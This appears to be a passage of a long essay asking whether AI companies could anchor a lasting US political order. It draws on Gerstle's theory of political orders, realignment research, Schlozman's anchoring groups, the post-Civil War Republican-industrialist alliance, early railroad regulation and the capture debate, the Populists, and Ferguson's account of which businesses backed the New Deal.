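# Could AI firms anchor a durable political order, and what happens to oversight if they do

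## What a political order is and how to tell whether one exists

A political order is a combination of ideas, policies and groups of supporters that shapes a country's politics for decades, outlasting any one government. The historians Steve Fraser and Gary Gerstle set out the concept in 1989 in a book about the New Deal, the programme of business regulation, union rights and social insurance that US President Franklin Roosevelt began in the 1930s. Gerstle has since described a second order, which he calls neoliberal. It took shape under Ronald Reagan in the 1980s and left to free markets much of what New Dealers had wanted government to manage. Gerstle thinks it has been breaking down since the financial crisis of 2008.

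If he is right, there may be room for a successor. One candidate is the coalition of companies that develop AI, the chip and cloud firms that supply them, their investors, and the politicians who make AI growth a central aim. Its members disagree about many things, including regulation. Walter Russell Mead, in *The Rise of the Tech Hamiltonians*, wrote that Donald Trump's coalition could reshape American politics. Kabaservice (2026), in *What Silicon Valley can learn from the Eastern Establishment*, describes Silicon Valley's entrepreneurs as former outsiders who have become a "governing class" but still lack the public responsibility and institutional "glue" of earlier American elites.

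A change of government would test whether AI firms had anchored a political order. Suppose the party that most of them backed loses both the White House and Congress. The winners could repeal the industry's gains, perhaps a federal rule overriding state AI laws or quick permits for data centres. Or they could leave those gains in place because their own voters, donors and advisers had come to take them for granted. The second outcome would suggest that an order exists, which would help the industry far more than a friendly president. It would then matter a great deal whether anyone outside the industry could still test its products, publish the results and stop a dangerous release.

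### Ideas, supporters and the limits of the possible

Gerstle defines a political order as "a constellation of ideologies, policies, and constituencies" that outlasts the two-, four- and six-year cycles of American elections. In *Out with the old*, the political theorist Jan-Werner Müller (2022) calls this definition inelegant but clear enough. The New Deal order had all three. Its voters included immigrant families in northern cities and white Protestants in the South. Unions supplied many of its organisers, and some industries joined because they expected to profit from full employment and mass consumption. The idea that united these groups behind one programme was that capitalism, left alone, did more damage than society could bear, so a strong federal government had to manage it.

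In an interview with the investment firm William Blair, Gerstle said that an order also needs a moral element, a "vision of the good life" that wins over important parts of the electorate. New Dealers held that people could not really enjoy their freedom without some security and education. Neoliberals thought intrusive government prevented people from enjoying it by keeping them from experimenting and starting businesses. Either idea is simple enough for a voter to grasp and act on. A forecast of higher productivity, even an accurate one, does not by itself give voters such a vision.

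An order also narrows what politicians regard as possible. Gerstle therefore looks at whether the opposition, when it finally wins office, accepts the dominant party's core policies or dismantles them. Dwight Eisenhower, a Republican, kept the heart of the New Deal in the 1950s, and Bill Clinton, a Democrat, extended Reagan's market reforms in the 1990s. By contrast, Woodrow Wilson won two presidential elections and his Democrats built a large federal state during the First World War, but the Republicans who followed in the 1920s felt no pressure to govern as he had and took it apart.

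A political order is different from an election victory, a lobby or a party. A lobby may want only a tax credit or a looser rule, and can get it without changing how the rest of the country thinks. A party is an organisation that competes for control of government, and it can outlive several orders. The Democrats founded the New Deal order and, sixty years later, governed inside the neoliberal one.

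Gerstle argues that political orders begin mainly because of economic crises, the Great Depression for one order and the long slump of the 1970s for the other. When established remedies stop working, politicians turn to ideas from the margins. The free-market economics of Friedrich Hayek and Milton Friedman had been available for decades before inflation and unemployment rose together in the 1970s and politicians in Washington began to take it seriously. Each of the two orders lasted thirty to forty years, but Gerstle declines to treat that as a rule.

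### The search for a regular cycle

Political scientists had earlier looked for a stricter pattern in how people voted. V. O. Key's *A Theory of Critical Elections* (1955) described elections in which voters are unusually engaged and the division between the two parties' supporters shifts sharply, with the new division lasting for several elections. A lasting change in which groups support which party is called a realignment.

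Key's main evidence came from New England in 1928, when the Democratic candidate Al Smith drew in poorer, urban, Catholic voters from recent immigrant families. Key compared Somerville, a city of 104,000 beside Boston with a large immigrant population, with Ashfield, a mostly Protestant farming community of 860. During the 1920s, the Democratic share rose steeply in Somerville and fell in Ashfield, where Democrats were already few. The gap remained in 1952. Key also grouped about sixty Massachusetts towns and cities by how far they had moved towards or away from the Democrats, and found the same split. Its persistence is striking, although he had only local totals and so could not follow individual voters.

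He also took the 25 New Hampshire towns that had swung hardest to the Democrats between 1928 and 1932, at the bottom of the Depression, and followed them through later elections. They fairly soon returned to about their old position relative to other towns. Even when a swing looks historic on election night, it is impossible to tell from that result alone whether it will last.

Walter Dean Burnham made Key's idea into a theory of American history. Velasco (2017) recounts in *Walter Dean Burnham* that Burnham's 1970 book *Critical Elections and the Mainsprings of American Politics* describes long periods of stability that break at regular intervals. The economy changes constantly, while the constitutional structure is old and organised interests guard access to government. People hurt by economic change turn to the state and get little from it. Their grievances build up for two or three decades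 until some event sets off an upheaval, and new alliances form and harden until the next upheaval. Scholars usually dated the upheavals to 1860, 1896 and 1932, which made another one due around 1968.

No classic realignment occurred. Republicans began winning the presidency regularly, but Democrats kept the House of Representatives until 1994. David Mayhew, who had once believed in realignment theory, told Velasco that he gave it up partly for this reason and partly because he had read more nineteenth-century history. In *Electoral Realignments* (2002), Mayhew broke the theory into fifteen claims and concluded that none held up, including the claim that realignments occur at regular intervals. According to a review in the Claremont Review of Books, he found the 1896 election highly overrated and made a case for neglected contests such as 1874–76, 1912, 1920 and 1948. He accepted the importance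 of 1860 and 1932 but thought a civil war and the country's worst depression too extreme to generalise from. He argued that scandals, blunders and wars move voters and don't follow a regular schedule. The reviewer thought Mayhew had gone somewhat too far. Several of the fifteen claims had only one or a few defenders, and one can reject a sharp line between critical and ordinary elections while still ranking some above others.

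In *Party Systems and Realignments in the United States, 1868–2004*, James E. Campbell (2006) used 35 presidential and 69 congressional elections to test only whether the national balance between the parties had shifted substantially and stayed shifted. He found that it had. The Democratic share of the two-party presidential vote was about eight percentage points higher on average in 1932–64 than in 1896–1928. The Democrats' decline in the 1890s was smaller, about four points, and is statistically significant by the usual test only if the three-way race of 1912 is left out, though the House results show the shift clearly. The next realignment came in stages, with lasting Republican gains in presidential voting from 1968 and in the House from 1994. Campbell also found a shift towards the Democrats in 1874–76, one of Mayhew's neglected contests.

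Campbell did not test for regular intervals, but the gaps between his dates range from about twenty years to nearly forty. Lasting shifts in party support do happen, then, but not at regular intervals. Peter Nardulli's *The Concept of a Critical Realignment, Electoral Behavior, and Political Change* analyses presidential elections from 1828 to 1984 and reaches a compatible conclusion, that scholars were right to be dissatisfied with realignment as a theory of political change but would lose a useful concept if they also abandoned the critical realignment.

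Most of this criticism doesn't apply to Gerstle's looser concept, which never required a regular schedule or a single decisive election. But Mayhew's stress on accident is still a problem for anyone trying to predict the next order. In their 2002 book *The Emerging Democratic Majority*, John Judis and Ruy Teixeira argued from trends in work, values and geography that a stable Democratic majority would probably exist by 2010. The Claremont reviewer objected that anyone can assemble a majority on paper, and in 2010 Republicans took back the House.

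### Does one order really cover so much?

Historians and economists have a different complaint, that Gerstle's orders include too much. Gerstle argues that contradictions can strengthen an order because different outlooks attract different voters, so he counts both stern defenders of family values and easy-going cosmopolitans as part of neoliberalism. Müller replies that a concept loses its power to explain outcomes if it can include everything and its opposite. He particularly doubts that the New Left of the 1960s belongs in the story of neoliberalism's rise. Persuasion's *Nailing Neoliberalism to the Wall* notes that people on both the left and the right now use the label for anything from powerful technology companies to identity politics.

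Kaplan (2024), reviewing Gerstle's *The Rise and Fall of the Neoliberal Order*, accepts Gerstle's concept of a political order but doubts that the neoliberal order has ended. In Gerstle's theory, an order falls when a rival programme replaces it, and Kaplan sees no such programme. Presidents Obama and Biden mostly worked within Clinton's framework, and the populist right mostly continued to rely on markets. Müller also thinks that what remains of the old order could last for quite some time. If so, the rise of AI firms might turn out to be a late phase of the neoliberal order, which was friendly to technology entrepreneurs from the start.

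There may also be no single order that covers all of politics. Karen Orren and Stephen Skowronek, whose criticism of Burnham is summarised by Velasco, see several overlapping arrangements, each with its own beginning and end. On that view, an AI coalition could dominate industrial policy for a generation and have little say over health care or immigration.

The hardest objection for the AI case comes from the economists Kuziemko and Naidu, who ask in *Review of "The Rise and Fall of the Neoliberal Order"* whether neoliberalism was merely the political by-product of cheaper trade and cheaper transistors. Both parties might adopt similar policies because technology had changed the costs and benefits for everyone, without any coalition having beaten or persuaded its opponents. Two parties that each want more data centres could likewise be responding to the same facts. Before crediting the AI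 coalition with an order, we would want to see its opponents keep policies that its members had fought for and that a government could practicably have dropped.

### What holds a party to a programme

In his 2015 book *When Movements Anchor Parties*, Daniel Schlozman, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University, uses the term "anchoring groups" for organised groups that give a party votes, money or networks and in return shape its long-term agenda. Organised labour became one for the Democrats in the 1930s, and the Christian Right became one for the Republicans after the 1970s. Other movements failed to do so, including the Populists of the 1890s and the campaign against the Vietnam War. In *How to Take Over a Political Party*, Schlozman told Engler and Engler that many antiwar activists rose high in the Democratic Party but brought no organised movement with them, which he thinks is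 why the party has no lasting dovish force.

A party that allies with a group gains dependable supporters, and the group gains a party that will not abandon it when public attention moves elsewhere. The Christian Right kept its influence even after its share of the population stopped growing, and Schlozman traces the Supreme Court's threat to the abortion ruling *Roe v. Wade* to a very long project involving the whole Republican Party. Unions and the Christian Right both made sacrifices for their place in a party. Labour leaders lost some of their most dedicated organisers when they pushed out Communist-led unions in the late 1940s, and Christian conservatives came second to economic conservatives in Reagan's party. Neither group got everything it wanted. Unions, for instance, have repeatedly failed to win serious reform of labour law.

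Waging Nonviolence's *Should we disrupt the Democratic Party or try to take it over?* distinguishes anchors, which stay loyal to a single party over an extended period, from ordinary pressure groups, which push their issue in both parties. Schlozman's usual example of a pressure group is the pharmaceutical industry, which deals with both Democrats and Republicans and, in his view, cares about little besides its profits.

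He studied movements with members because votes are the main thing a movement can offer an American party. Election rules give new parties almost no chance, so a movement has to bargain with one of the two that exist. Even in quiet years, when a movement exerts influence through lobbying and routine campaign work, that influence depends on a mass base.

AI firms have plenty of money and good networks. But they have few employees relative to a national electorate, and their customers are not members in any useful sense, because paying for a chatbot doesn't commit anyone to vote as the company would like. Shareholders also give the firms a reason to stay on good terms with whichever party might win. By Schlozman's criteria, AI firms look much more like drug companies than like the unions of the 1930s.

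Other writers give money a larger role. The political scientist Thomas Ferguson's investment theory holds that parties compete mainly for the backing of blocs of major business investors. *Grand Next Party*, an essay in American Affairs, similarly attributes the lasting realignments of 1896 and 1932, and arguably those of the 1980s and 1990s, to corporate coalitions. It proposes partners for a new Republican coalition, including energy, mining and defence companies, regional finance, and technology firms that are not yet incumbents. But none of the essay's historical cases shows that money alone produced a realignment. Key found that Republicans in New England drew new support from all sorts of economic and social classes in 1896.

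In Reagan's party, economic conservatives set the priorities while Christian conservatives helped supply the votes. Firms with few voters might likewise lead a coalition if they found a partner that had voters and would accept second place for a long time. Schlozman did not test this for an industry, so it is an inference from his cases. The firms also may not need to be an anchor. Schlozman grants that campaigners for same-sex marriage won mainly by changing minds outside party politics, and an industry that wants only a few particular laws can do well as a lobby.

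### Five tests

Taken together, Gerstle's account of orders, Key's evidence on voters and Schlozman's on loyalty yield five tests.

| Test | What counts as passing | What counts as failing |
|---|---|---|
| A party that keeps winning | Over several election cycles it wins often enough that its rivals begin to adapt their own programme | It wins once or twice and then loses, and its rivals concede nothing |
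| Loyal voting groups | Identifiable groups move to the party and stay through several elections, bad years included | Groups swing to the party in one election and drift back, like the New Hampshire towns of 1932 |
| Committed business backers | Major firms or whole sectors go on supporting the programme when its party is out of office | Firms fund both sides, or follow whoever holds power |
| A guiding economic idea joined to a picture of the good life | Many voters can say what the idea is and what it offers people like them | The idea appeals mainly to investors and officials, or most voters see it as a threat |
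| Acquiescence by opponents | The other party takes office, has the votes to undo the core policies, and keeps them | The other party undoes them, as Republicans did in the 1920s |

A party can pass these tests without winning every election. Republicans won seven of the ten presidential elections from 1968 to 2004, by Campbell's count. Democrats held the House for most of those years, yet Gerstle still finds a neoliberal order in the period. A coalition can also pass some tests and fail others. If it has loyal voters and a popular idea but its opponents repeal its laws, it has built a strong party rather than an order. A coalition with rich backers but no voters of its own is closer to a well-funded lobby.

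The opposing party's acquiescence deserves the most weight and takes the longest to observe. Eisenhower took office after twenty years of Democratic presidents, and Clinton after twelve years of Republican ones. Until a hostile party has governed, evidence on voters, donors and ideas can support a forecast that an order is forming, but it cannot show that one exists. Even in office, a party that leaves a law in place because it lacks the votes to repeal it has not accepted the law, and one that keeps a law because technology leaves no practical alternative may not have accepted much either. Former opponents defending the policy as their own is stronger evidence of acceptance.

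### Regulators and safety checks

None of the five tests shows what happens to oversight. The New Deal order favoured active regulation and the neoliberal order favoured deregulation, and both lasted for decades. Analysing oversight requires three more terms.

Regulatory independence is a regulator's ability to decide without direction from the president, the legislature or the firms it regulates. Regulatory capture occurs when regulation comes to serve the regulated industry instead of the public. An agency can lose its independence without being captured, for example if it takes orders from the White House but treats the industry harshly. Capture does not require bribery, or even much visible lobbying. *Grand Next Party* points to research that finds only a weak link between lobbying campaigns and particular regulatory decisions, and suggests that business gets its way largely because its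 groups far outnumber those of ordinary citizens.

Safety oversight means testing, disclosure, incident reporting and enforcement aimed at serious harm from advanced AI. A country can have some of these without the others. For example, a law might require a developer to publish its test results but give no official the power to act on them.

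## 1860–1932: railroads, industrialists and the Republican order

The closest American precedent for a technological elite at the centre of a governing coalition is the alliance between industrialists and the Republican Party after the Civil War. Republicans won fourteen of the eighteen presidential elections from 1860 to 1928, while the United States went from a mostly agricultural country to the leading industrial one. Tanner Greer, an essayist and researcher of the Chinese Communist Party, describes the alliance in *The Making of a Techno-Nationalist Elite* (American Affairs, 2025). He calls the families who led it the Eastern Establishment and thinks Silicon Valley's leaders should study them.

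### What the Civil War changed

Before the Civil War, in Greer's account, the richest Americans had little to gain from national industrial development. Southern planters feared that a stronger national government would threaten slavery. New York merchants brokered the planters' cotton, and New England's textile mills spun it. Even the railroads were local. In 1860, no more than half a dozen lines crossed a state border.

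When Southern states seceded, the planters' representatives left Congress, and the Republicans who remained passed much of what Southerners had blocked. High tariffs protected American manufacturers, especially iron and steel makers. Over two generations, Republican majorities offered railroad and telegraph companies more than 120 million acres of public land. The government also lent the Union Pacific and Central Pacific railroads $16,000 in bonds for each mile of track on the plains and $48,000 in the mountains.

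To pay for the war, the government relied on bankers who sold its bonds to the public and advised it on a national banking system with a single currency. After the war, they raised money for railroads and factories in the same way. New York City had 167 bankers in 1864 and 1,800 in 1870. Within a few years of the war's end, railroads had laid about 35,000 miles of new track, more than the entire network of 1860. Greer also stresses friendships. Young men from the Northeast's leading families had served together as officers or run wartime charities with industrialists and financiers, and they kept working together in peacetime.

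Federal judges also helped the railroads. Before the 1880s, they usually let creditors break up an insolvent railroad and sell the pieces. They then began appointing the railroad's own managers to run it through bankruptcy, so that the line stayed whole and bondholders took the losses. Twelve of the 28 largest railroad systems went through such a "friendly" receivership. Between 1885 and 1900, the average reorganised company cut its fixed charges by about a third. Charles Elliott Perkins, president of the Chicago, Burlington and Quincy Railroad, thought filling Supreme Court vacancies was the most important thing a president did.

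### The voters

Railroad presidents and bankers could not win elections alone. The Republican coalition also included prosperous Midwestern farmers, many of them Union veterans, and the Protestant clergy and small-business owners of New England and New York. Black men in the South also voted Republican, until white Democrats drove most of them from the polls after Reconstruction, the federal effort to remake the defeated South.

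Each of the main Northern groups got something from the industrial programme. Tariffs protected small manufacturers as well as large ones, and wool producers received special terms to keep them loyal. Tariff revenue also paid for generous pensions to Union veterans, which gave them a personal reason to support the duties. Industrialists sometimes spent their own money on the coalition. J. P. Morgan lent $2.5 million to keep pensions paid during a federal budget shortfall, and the electrical manufacturer George Westinghouse financed a national gathering of the main veterans' organisation. The steelmakers' association distributed about a million tracts before the 1888 election and set up local clubs to debate the tariff.

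Southerners and rural Westerners gained much less, as Greer concedes in *35 Theses on the WASPs* (2026), and they resisted for decades. The tariff raised the price many of them paid for manufactured goods. They also objected to the gold standard, which tied the dollar to a fixed quantity of gold. This reassured the foreign investors who held railroad bonds, but it limited the money supply when farm prices were falling and farmers were deep in debt.

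Democrats' one good chance to undo the programme before 1900 came in 1893, when they controlled the presidency and both houses of Congress for the first time since before the war. But President Grover Cleveland defended the gold standard, and Congress made only modest cuts to the tariff in 1894. The Republican order was strong at that point, judged by whether its opponents kept its core policies. It was weaker under Woodrow Wilson, whose Democrats cut tariffs sharply in 1913, though Republicans raised them again in 1922.

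### Three conditions for a governing class

Greer draws a general rule from this history: a governing class needs a political coalition that it both serves and influences, an economic base that makes its members rich and gives them common interests, and institutions and customs of its own, so that its members know and trust one another. It needs the coalition and the economic base to have the power to lead, and the common interests and culture to act together.

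The Eastern Establishment met all these conditions. Its economic base was the new industry, and its coalition was the Republican Party. Boarding schools such as Groton (founded in 1884) and Hotchkiss (1892) gave its sons a common upbringing, and Harvard began holding entrance examinations outside Boston. Families from politics and industry intermarried. During Theodore Roosevelt's presidency (1901–1909), the vice president and several cabinet members had worked in railroads.

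Greer thinks today's technology leaders fall well short. His essay reviews *The Technological Republic*, in which Alexander Karp and Nicholas Zamiska, executives at the data and defence company Palantir, call for a union of the state and the software industry. Greer agrees that engineers owe the country something but finds no plan in the book for turning them into a governing class. *The Technological Republic* doesn't say which voters such a class would serve or what it would offer them. He also thinks the industrialists of the late nineteenth century understood that technological development needs a governing coalition and that someone has to win over its members. In his view, their successors have mostly forgotten this.

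In a podcast interview quoted by Kabaservice, Greer said that some people in Silicon Valley have a tactical alliance with Donald Trump's movement but little sense that they must look after the regions that vote for it. He complains that they are "not properly ambitious". On his blog, The Scholar's Stage, he suspects that the people running and funding AI laboratories have vastly underestimated the chance that political forces could slow or stop them. Hecker, in *The technologists who would rule*, applies the same three conditions and reaches a similar conclusion. He thinks money is the least of the technologists' problems and calls their attempts to build a coalition "halting at best". He sees little support for them in either party, since many Republicans put nativism ahead of growth and many Democrats put equity ahead of it.

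### How united was the elite?

Geoff Kabaservice, a historian at the Niskanen Center, a think tank in Washington, replied to Greer in May 2026. He accepts that an Eastern Establishment existed and mattered, but disputes that it dominated business and government for seventy years or carried out a coordinated plan. He argues that companies fought each other viciously and often couldn't agree internally. He cites the Corning Glass Works, whose president, Amory Houghton Jr., reportedly refused to employ any "damned college graduates" and would not automate the production of light bulbs. Houghton's sons secretly hired scientists and kept the company solvent.

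Kabaservice also points to almost continuous revolt. Populists, Progressives, unions and a sizeable Socialist Party all attacked the industrial order, with some success. The Supreme Court upheld the break-up of Standard Oil in 1911, and Congress created the Federal Reserve in 1913, partly so the country would not depend on private bankers in the next financial panic. Republican presidents, including Theodore Roosevelt and William Howard Taft, supported many of the reforms and prosecuted industrialists' companies, so it is hard to call the party the instrument of one class.

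Greer partly conceded this point when a critic cited the independence of state governments and the constant rebellions inside and outside the parties. He said he had deliberately written of a governing class rather than a ruling class, meaning that the Establishment had probably the strongest voice in the coalition that usually won. It lost some elections and some arguments within the party, and for most of the period it did not even control New York City. It had to persuade a majority of voters to trust it with wealth and power, and Greer thinks it earned much of that trust by governing well. He still considers its influence dominant, because the gold standard and the tariff survived and the farmers' revolts failed. The critic replied that this evidence covers only national policy, when states and cities still made most of the rules for banking, labour and land.

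This narrower version of Greer's argument is more convincing than the phrase "seventy-year dominance" in his original essay. It is also more useful for judging the AI coalition, because an industry could have the most influence over national technology policy and still lose most of its fights with state legislatures.

Kabaservice also objects that a later elite did better. Between 1940 and 1970, after the Depression had discredited many old Republican policies, members of the same families accepted higher taxes and more regulation, and some served presidents of both parties. Output per person grew much faster then than between 1870 and 1940, and society became more equal. The comparison is a little unfair to the earlier elite, because 1870–1940 includes the Depression, while 1940–1970 includes the recovery and the war boom. It also can't show how much of the growth the elite's conduct caused.

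Greer therefore wants Silicon Valley to commit to a political coalition, as the industrialists did, while Kabaservice wants it to stay nonpartisan. He warns that leaning visibly towards Trump's movement makes the next Democratic government more likely to treat the industry harshly. In the nineteenth century, commitment to one party brought industry large rewards as long as that party kept winning.

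### From state railroad laws to a federal commission

States made the first serious attempts to control railroad rates. Railroads cut their prices where several lines competed and charged more in towns with only one line, often for a shorter journey. Farmers and merchants in those towns demanded protection, and Illinois passed laws against unjust discrimination in 1871 and 1873. In *Munn v. Illinois*, an 1877 case about grain warehouses, the Supreme Court let the state regulate businesses that handled interstate trade, at least until Congress acted.

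The U.S. Supreme Court took a different view in *Wabash, St. Louis and Pacific Railway Company v. Illinois*, decided on 25 October 1886. The Wabash railroad had charged $39 to carry 26,000 pounds of goods from Peoria, Illinois, to New York City, but $65 for the same weight from Gilman, Illinois, which was 86 miles closer. Illinois law forbade charging as much or more for the shorter distance, with a penalty of up to $5,000 and triple damages for the customer. The Illinois Supreme Court thought the law could apply to the part of the trip inside Illinois, because Congress had not yet regulated such traffic.

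Justice Samuel Miller, writing for the majority, rejected this. A shipment from Illinois to New York was interstate commerce from start to finish, and the Constitution gave Congress alone the power to regulate it. Illinois could still regulate trips within its borders, such as from Cairo to Chicago. There was no federal statute to override the Illinois law, and the ruling barred the states from regulating the most important traffic before any federal regulator existed. Critics of overriding state AI laws fear the same result today.

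The gap between the *Wabash* ruling and federal regulation was short. The Senate Select Committee on Interstate Commerce, chaired by Shelby Cullom of Illinois, had argued for national regulation in January 1886, nine months before the ruling, and both houses had passed their own bills by the end of July. The ruling made a compromise between the two bills more urgent. Cleveland signed the Interstate Commerce Act in February 1887, and it took effect in April. According to *President Roosevelt's Railroad Policy* (Dartmouth Alumni Magazine, 1905), the act banned unreasonable rates and discrimination between customers, required railroads to publish their prices, and set up the Interstate Commerce Commission to enforce the law. *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (Lancieri and Zingales, 2022) calls the commission the first government agency to regulate an important sector of the American economy.

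States continued to regulate railroads. In a speech printed in August 1899 by The News & Observer, a North Carolina newspaper, the speaker counted railroad commissions in at least 34 states. That fits poorly with Greer's description of a national market "unencumbered by state regulation". But states no longer controlled long-distance rates, and from 1890 federal courts also reviewed the rates states set on local traffic to ensure railroads received a fair return.

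The new federal commission was weak. It could investigate complaints and issue orders, but it needed a court to enforce its orders. In 1897 the Supreme Court ruled that the commission had no power to set future rates. In another case that year, the Court read the act's ban on charging more for a shorter trip so narrowly that railroads could usually avoid it by pointing to competition at the more distant town.

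### Olney's advice and the dispute over capture

In 1892 Perkins, the railroad president, wanted to abolish the Interstate Commerce Commission. Richard Olney, a Boston railroad lawyer who became Cleveland's attorney general the following year, advised him not to try. Olney wrote that an attack would probably fail, and that if it stressed how useless the commission was, Congress might give the commission real power. He thought the commission already satisfied the public's demand for supervision of the railroads, even though that supervision was "almost entirely nominal". He expected it to lean further towards the railroads' view as it aged, and to become "a sort of barrier between the business corporations and the people". The New York Review of Books printed the key passage in 1973 but dated the letter to 1894.

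Olney's letter is an early description of regulatory capture, but it was a prediction, so it doesn't show that the commissioners had already begun to serve the railroads. It also suggests that at least one major railroad president still regarded the commission as an enemy five years after its creation, which is some evidence against the view that the railroads designed it.

The historian Gabriel Kolko came close to arguing that they did. In *Railroads and Regulation* (1965), he described an industry facing price wars and falling profits. Railroads had tried to stop the price wars by forming pools, agreements to share out traffic, but members kept cheating with secret discounts. Kolko concluded that the more far-sighted railroad leaders wanted federal regulation to stop the price wars after the pools had failed. He was a socialist, but his argument also appealed to libertarians. In the Mises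 Institute's *The Progressive Era*, Murray Rothbard quotes Albert Fink, who ran the railroads' main pool, as writing in 1876 that cooperation might require some government authority.

Bradley and Donway, in *Gabriel Kolko's "Political Capitalism"*, reply that Kolko mistook what businessmen conceded for what they wanted. Charles Francis Adams Jr., president of the Union Pacific, told senators in 1885 that he wanted a commission with power only to investigate and publish. He accepted a little more when they made clear that this would not be enough. Bradley and Donway also accuse Kolko of misquoting his sources. Kolko presented Fink as urging Congress in 1882 to legalise pools at once. In the full testimony, Fink was describing what government should do if voluntary efforts failed, and on the next page he said it would be better for government not to interfere for now, and perhaps ever.

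The act also banned pools outright, which counts against the strongest version of Kolko's argument. If the railroads wanted a government-backed cartel, they did not get one in 1887. They did have some influence, though. Strub, in a student paper at the University of Wisconsin–La Crosse, writes that many railroads had decided by 1886 that regulation was inevitable and that they had better shape it. Merchants had their own reasons for wanting a law, and after *Wabash* so did the states. William Novak, in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), adds that Americans created administrative agencies largely to escape the influence that companies already had over legislatures.

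Olney's prediction proved only partly right. Theodore Roosevelt asked Congress in 1905 for government supervision of rates, and Giocoli (2015) attributes the Hepburn Act of 1906, which gave the commission power to set maximum rates, to public pressure. Even Stephen B. Elkins, a Republican senator who had made much of his fortune from railroads and coal, conceded during the debate that railroads had committed "wrongs of every kind" (Elkins, 1906). Three years earlier he had sponsored a law against secret discounts. Many railroads welcomed that law because large customers had been extorting the discounts from them. Kolko's theory explains it better than it explains the Hepburn Act.

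Part of the disagreement comes from different ideas of good regulation. Most American economists at the time favoured tighter control. Giocoli thinks the better analysis came from a minority who argued that charging customers different prices was often an efficient way to cover a railroad's high fixed costs. If they were right, a commission that tolerated some price discrimination might have been serving the public as well as the railroads. On the evidence from these years, courts and a weak statute explain the commission's early failures better than capture does.

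### The Populists

The largest political revolt against this order came from indebted farmers in the South and West. They founded the People's Party, or Populists, whose 1892 platform called for public ownership of the railroads, a graduated income tax, savings banks run by the post office, and unlimited coinage of silver to put more money in circulation. The party's convention also endorsed the direct election of senators, whom state legislatures then chose. Its presidential candidate, James B. Weaver, won more than a million votes and carried several western states.

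In 1896 the Democrats took over the Populists' most popular issue, nominating William Jennings Bryan on a platform of free silver before the Populists had met to choose a candidate. The Populists could run someone else and split the silver vote, or support Bryan and risk disappearing into his party. They endorsed Bryan but gave him a different running mate. The Democrats got most of the Populists' votes without having to promise the movement a lasting place in the party.

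The Populists had little left to bargain with. The farmers' associations that had supplied their members were already in decline. In the South, local Populists had spent years fighting Democrats, sometimes in alliance with Republicans, and found it hard to explain why they now shared a candidate with them. Bryan then lost to William McKinley, whose campaign had far more money, so there were no federal jobs or new laws to hold the alliance together. The Populists fell short as an anchoring group because they brought the Democrats votes for one election but no durable organisation.

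Several of their demands became law anyway. Congress created postal savings banks in 1910. It had passed an income tax in 1894, which the Supreme Court struck down the next year, but a constitutional amendment allowed one in 1913. Another amendment that year provided for the direct election of senators. Free silver failed, and Congress formally adopted the gold standard in 1900. The federal government ran the railroads during the First World War and returned them to their owners in 1920.

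By then the People's Party no longer existed. The Republican coalition lasted until the Depression, which destroyed many of the Establishment's smaller fortunes and, in Greer's view, voters' confidence in its leadership. The Interstate Commerce Commission survived until the end of 1995.

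## 1932–2008: how the New Deal and neoliberal orders won over business and their opponents

When Franklin Roosevelt took office in March 1933, about a quarter of American workers were unemployed and thousands of banks had failed. Democrats held the White House for the next twenty years, and their Republican successor, Dwight Eisenhower, kept most of their programs. Historians disagree about how much of that success the Democrats owed to business.

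### Votes, wages and the American standard of living

The Democrats' immigrant voters in the North and their white voters in the South had little in common besides the Depression. Gerstle told William Blair that southern Democrats in Congress would support Roosevelt's economic laws only if he left segregation alone, and Roosevelt agreed because he couldn't pass the laws without them. Congress excluded farm labour and domestic service, the main jobs open to many Black southerners, from both Social Security and the new law on unions. Black voters still moved to the Democrats in the 1930s and 1940s, as large numbers of Black families left for northern cities, and the party would eventually have to choose between them and the segregationists.

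The National Labor Relations Act of 1935, usually called the Wagner Act, protected workers who joined a union and required employers to bargain with any union that a majority of their workers had chosen. By Gerstle's figures, union membership grew from under three million to more than fifteen million, or from less than a tenth of the workforce to over a third.

Many New Dealers came to share the economist John Maynard Keynes's view that government should spend more when private demand falls. The programme offered voters a steady job and more to buy, so few needed to know the theory. Fraser (1989), in *The 'Labor Question'*, writes that by the end of the Second World War the "American Standard of Living" had become the overriding domestic issue. Militant workers had demanded control of the workplace in 1919, but by 1946 the unions' main demand was full employment. Gerstle adds that this vision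 of plenty had an egalitarian side, since New Dealers wanted every American to be able to join the consumer market, whatever their class, race or religion.

### Which companies could afford the New Deal

Thomas Ferguson uses his investment theory to try to explain which companies supported Roosevelt and why. He argues that parties compete first for blocs of large investors, not for the voter in the middle, as a common model in political science assumes. In his view, ordinary voters lack the time and money to follow trade or banking policy, let alone pay for campaigns about it. Large investors have both, and a change in a tariff or a tax can determine whether their plans succeed. Voters then choose among the programmes that some bloc is willing to finance, so a policy that most of them want may never appear on the ballot if no major investor will pay for it. Unions can become investors too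 if enough workers pool their money.

Ferguson (1984), in *From Normalcy to New Deal*, placed the largest industrial companies on a chart with two axes. One axis measured how much a company had to fear from organised labour, using wages as a share of value added, which is roughly the value of output minus the cost of materials. A 10 per cent raise costs a company 5 per cent of its value added if wages make up 50 per cent of it, but only 2 per cent if they make up 20 per cent. The figures came mostly from the 1929 census of manufactures, which covered industries rather than individual firms, so Ferguson gave each company its industry's average. He conceded that some firms would resist unions harder than their wage share suggested, for example because a union might expose dangerous working conditions.

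The other axis ran from nationalist to internationalist in five steps. Companies that were strong in world markets gained from low tariffs and open trade, while those that struggled against imports wanted protection. Ferguson ranked companies by judging which policies would have raised their profits, relying largely on the historian Mira Wilkins's account of how American firms expanded abroad.

Textile and steel companies, which had large wage bills and wanted tariffs, belonged to the old Republican coalition. By contrast, Standard Oil of New Jersey and General Electric used a lot of machinery per worker and did much of their business abroad, so they could tolerate unions and gained from freer trade. AI developers would resemble these two companies, since they have few employees for their revenue and customers all over the world. DuPont, the chemical company, depended on tariffs to keep out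 German competitors. It was also the main owner of General Motors, and Ferguson thinks it held back the carmaker's expansion overseas.

General Electric had more business overseas than its rival Westinghouse and had begun making household appliances, where wages were a smaller share of value added. Westinghouse's political efforts for the New Deal always seemed to lag slightly behind General Electric's, as the theory would predict.

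Ferguson also explains why this bloc gained power when it did. The First World War had turned the United States from a debtor into a creditor, and foreigners could repay American loans more easily if they could sell goods in America. The boom of the 1920s then enlarged the capital-intensive firms. During the Depression, many companies cared more about surviving at home than about foreign markets, and Roosevelt's trade policy was at first essentially protectionist. His government did not combine labour and welfare laws with a serious push for freer trade until 1935 and 1936.

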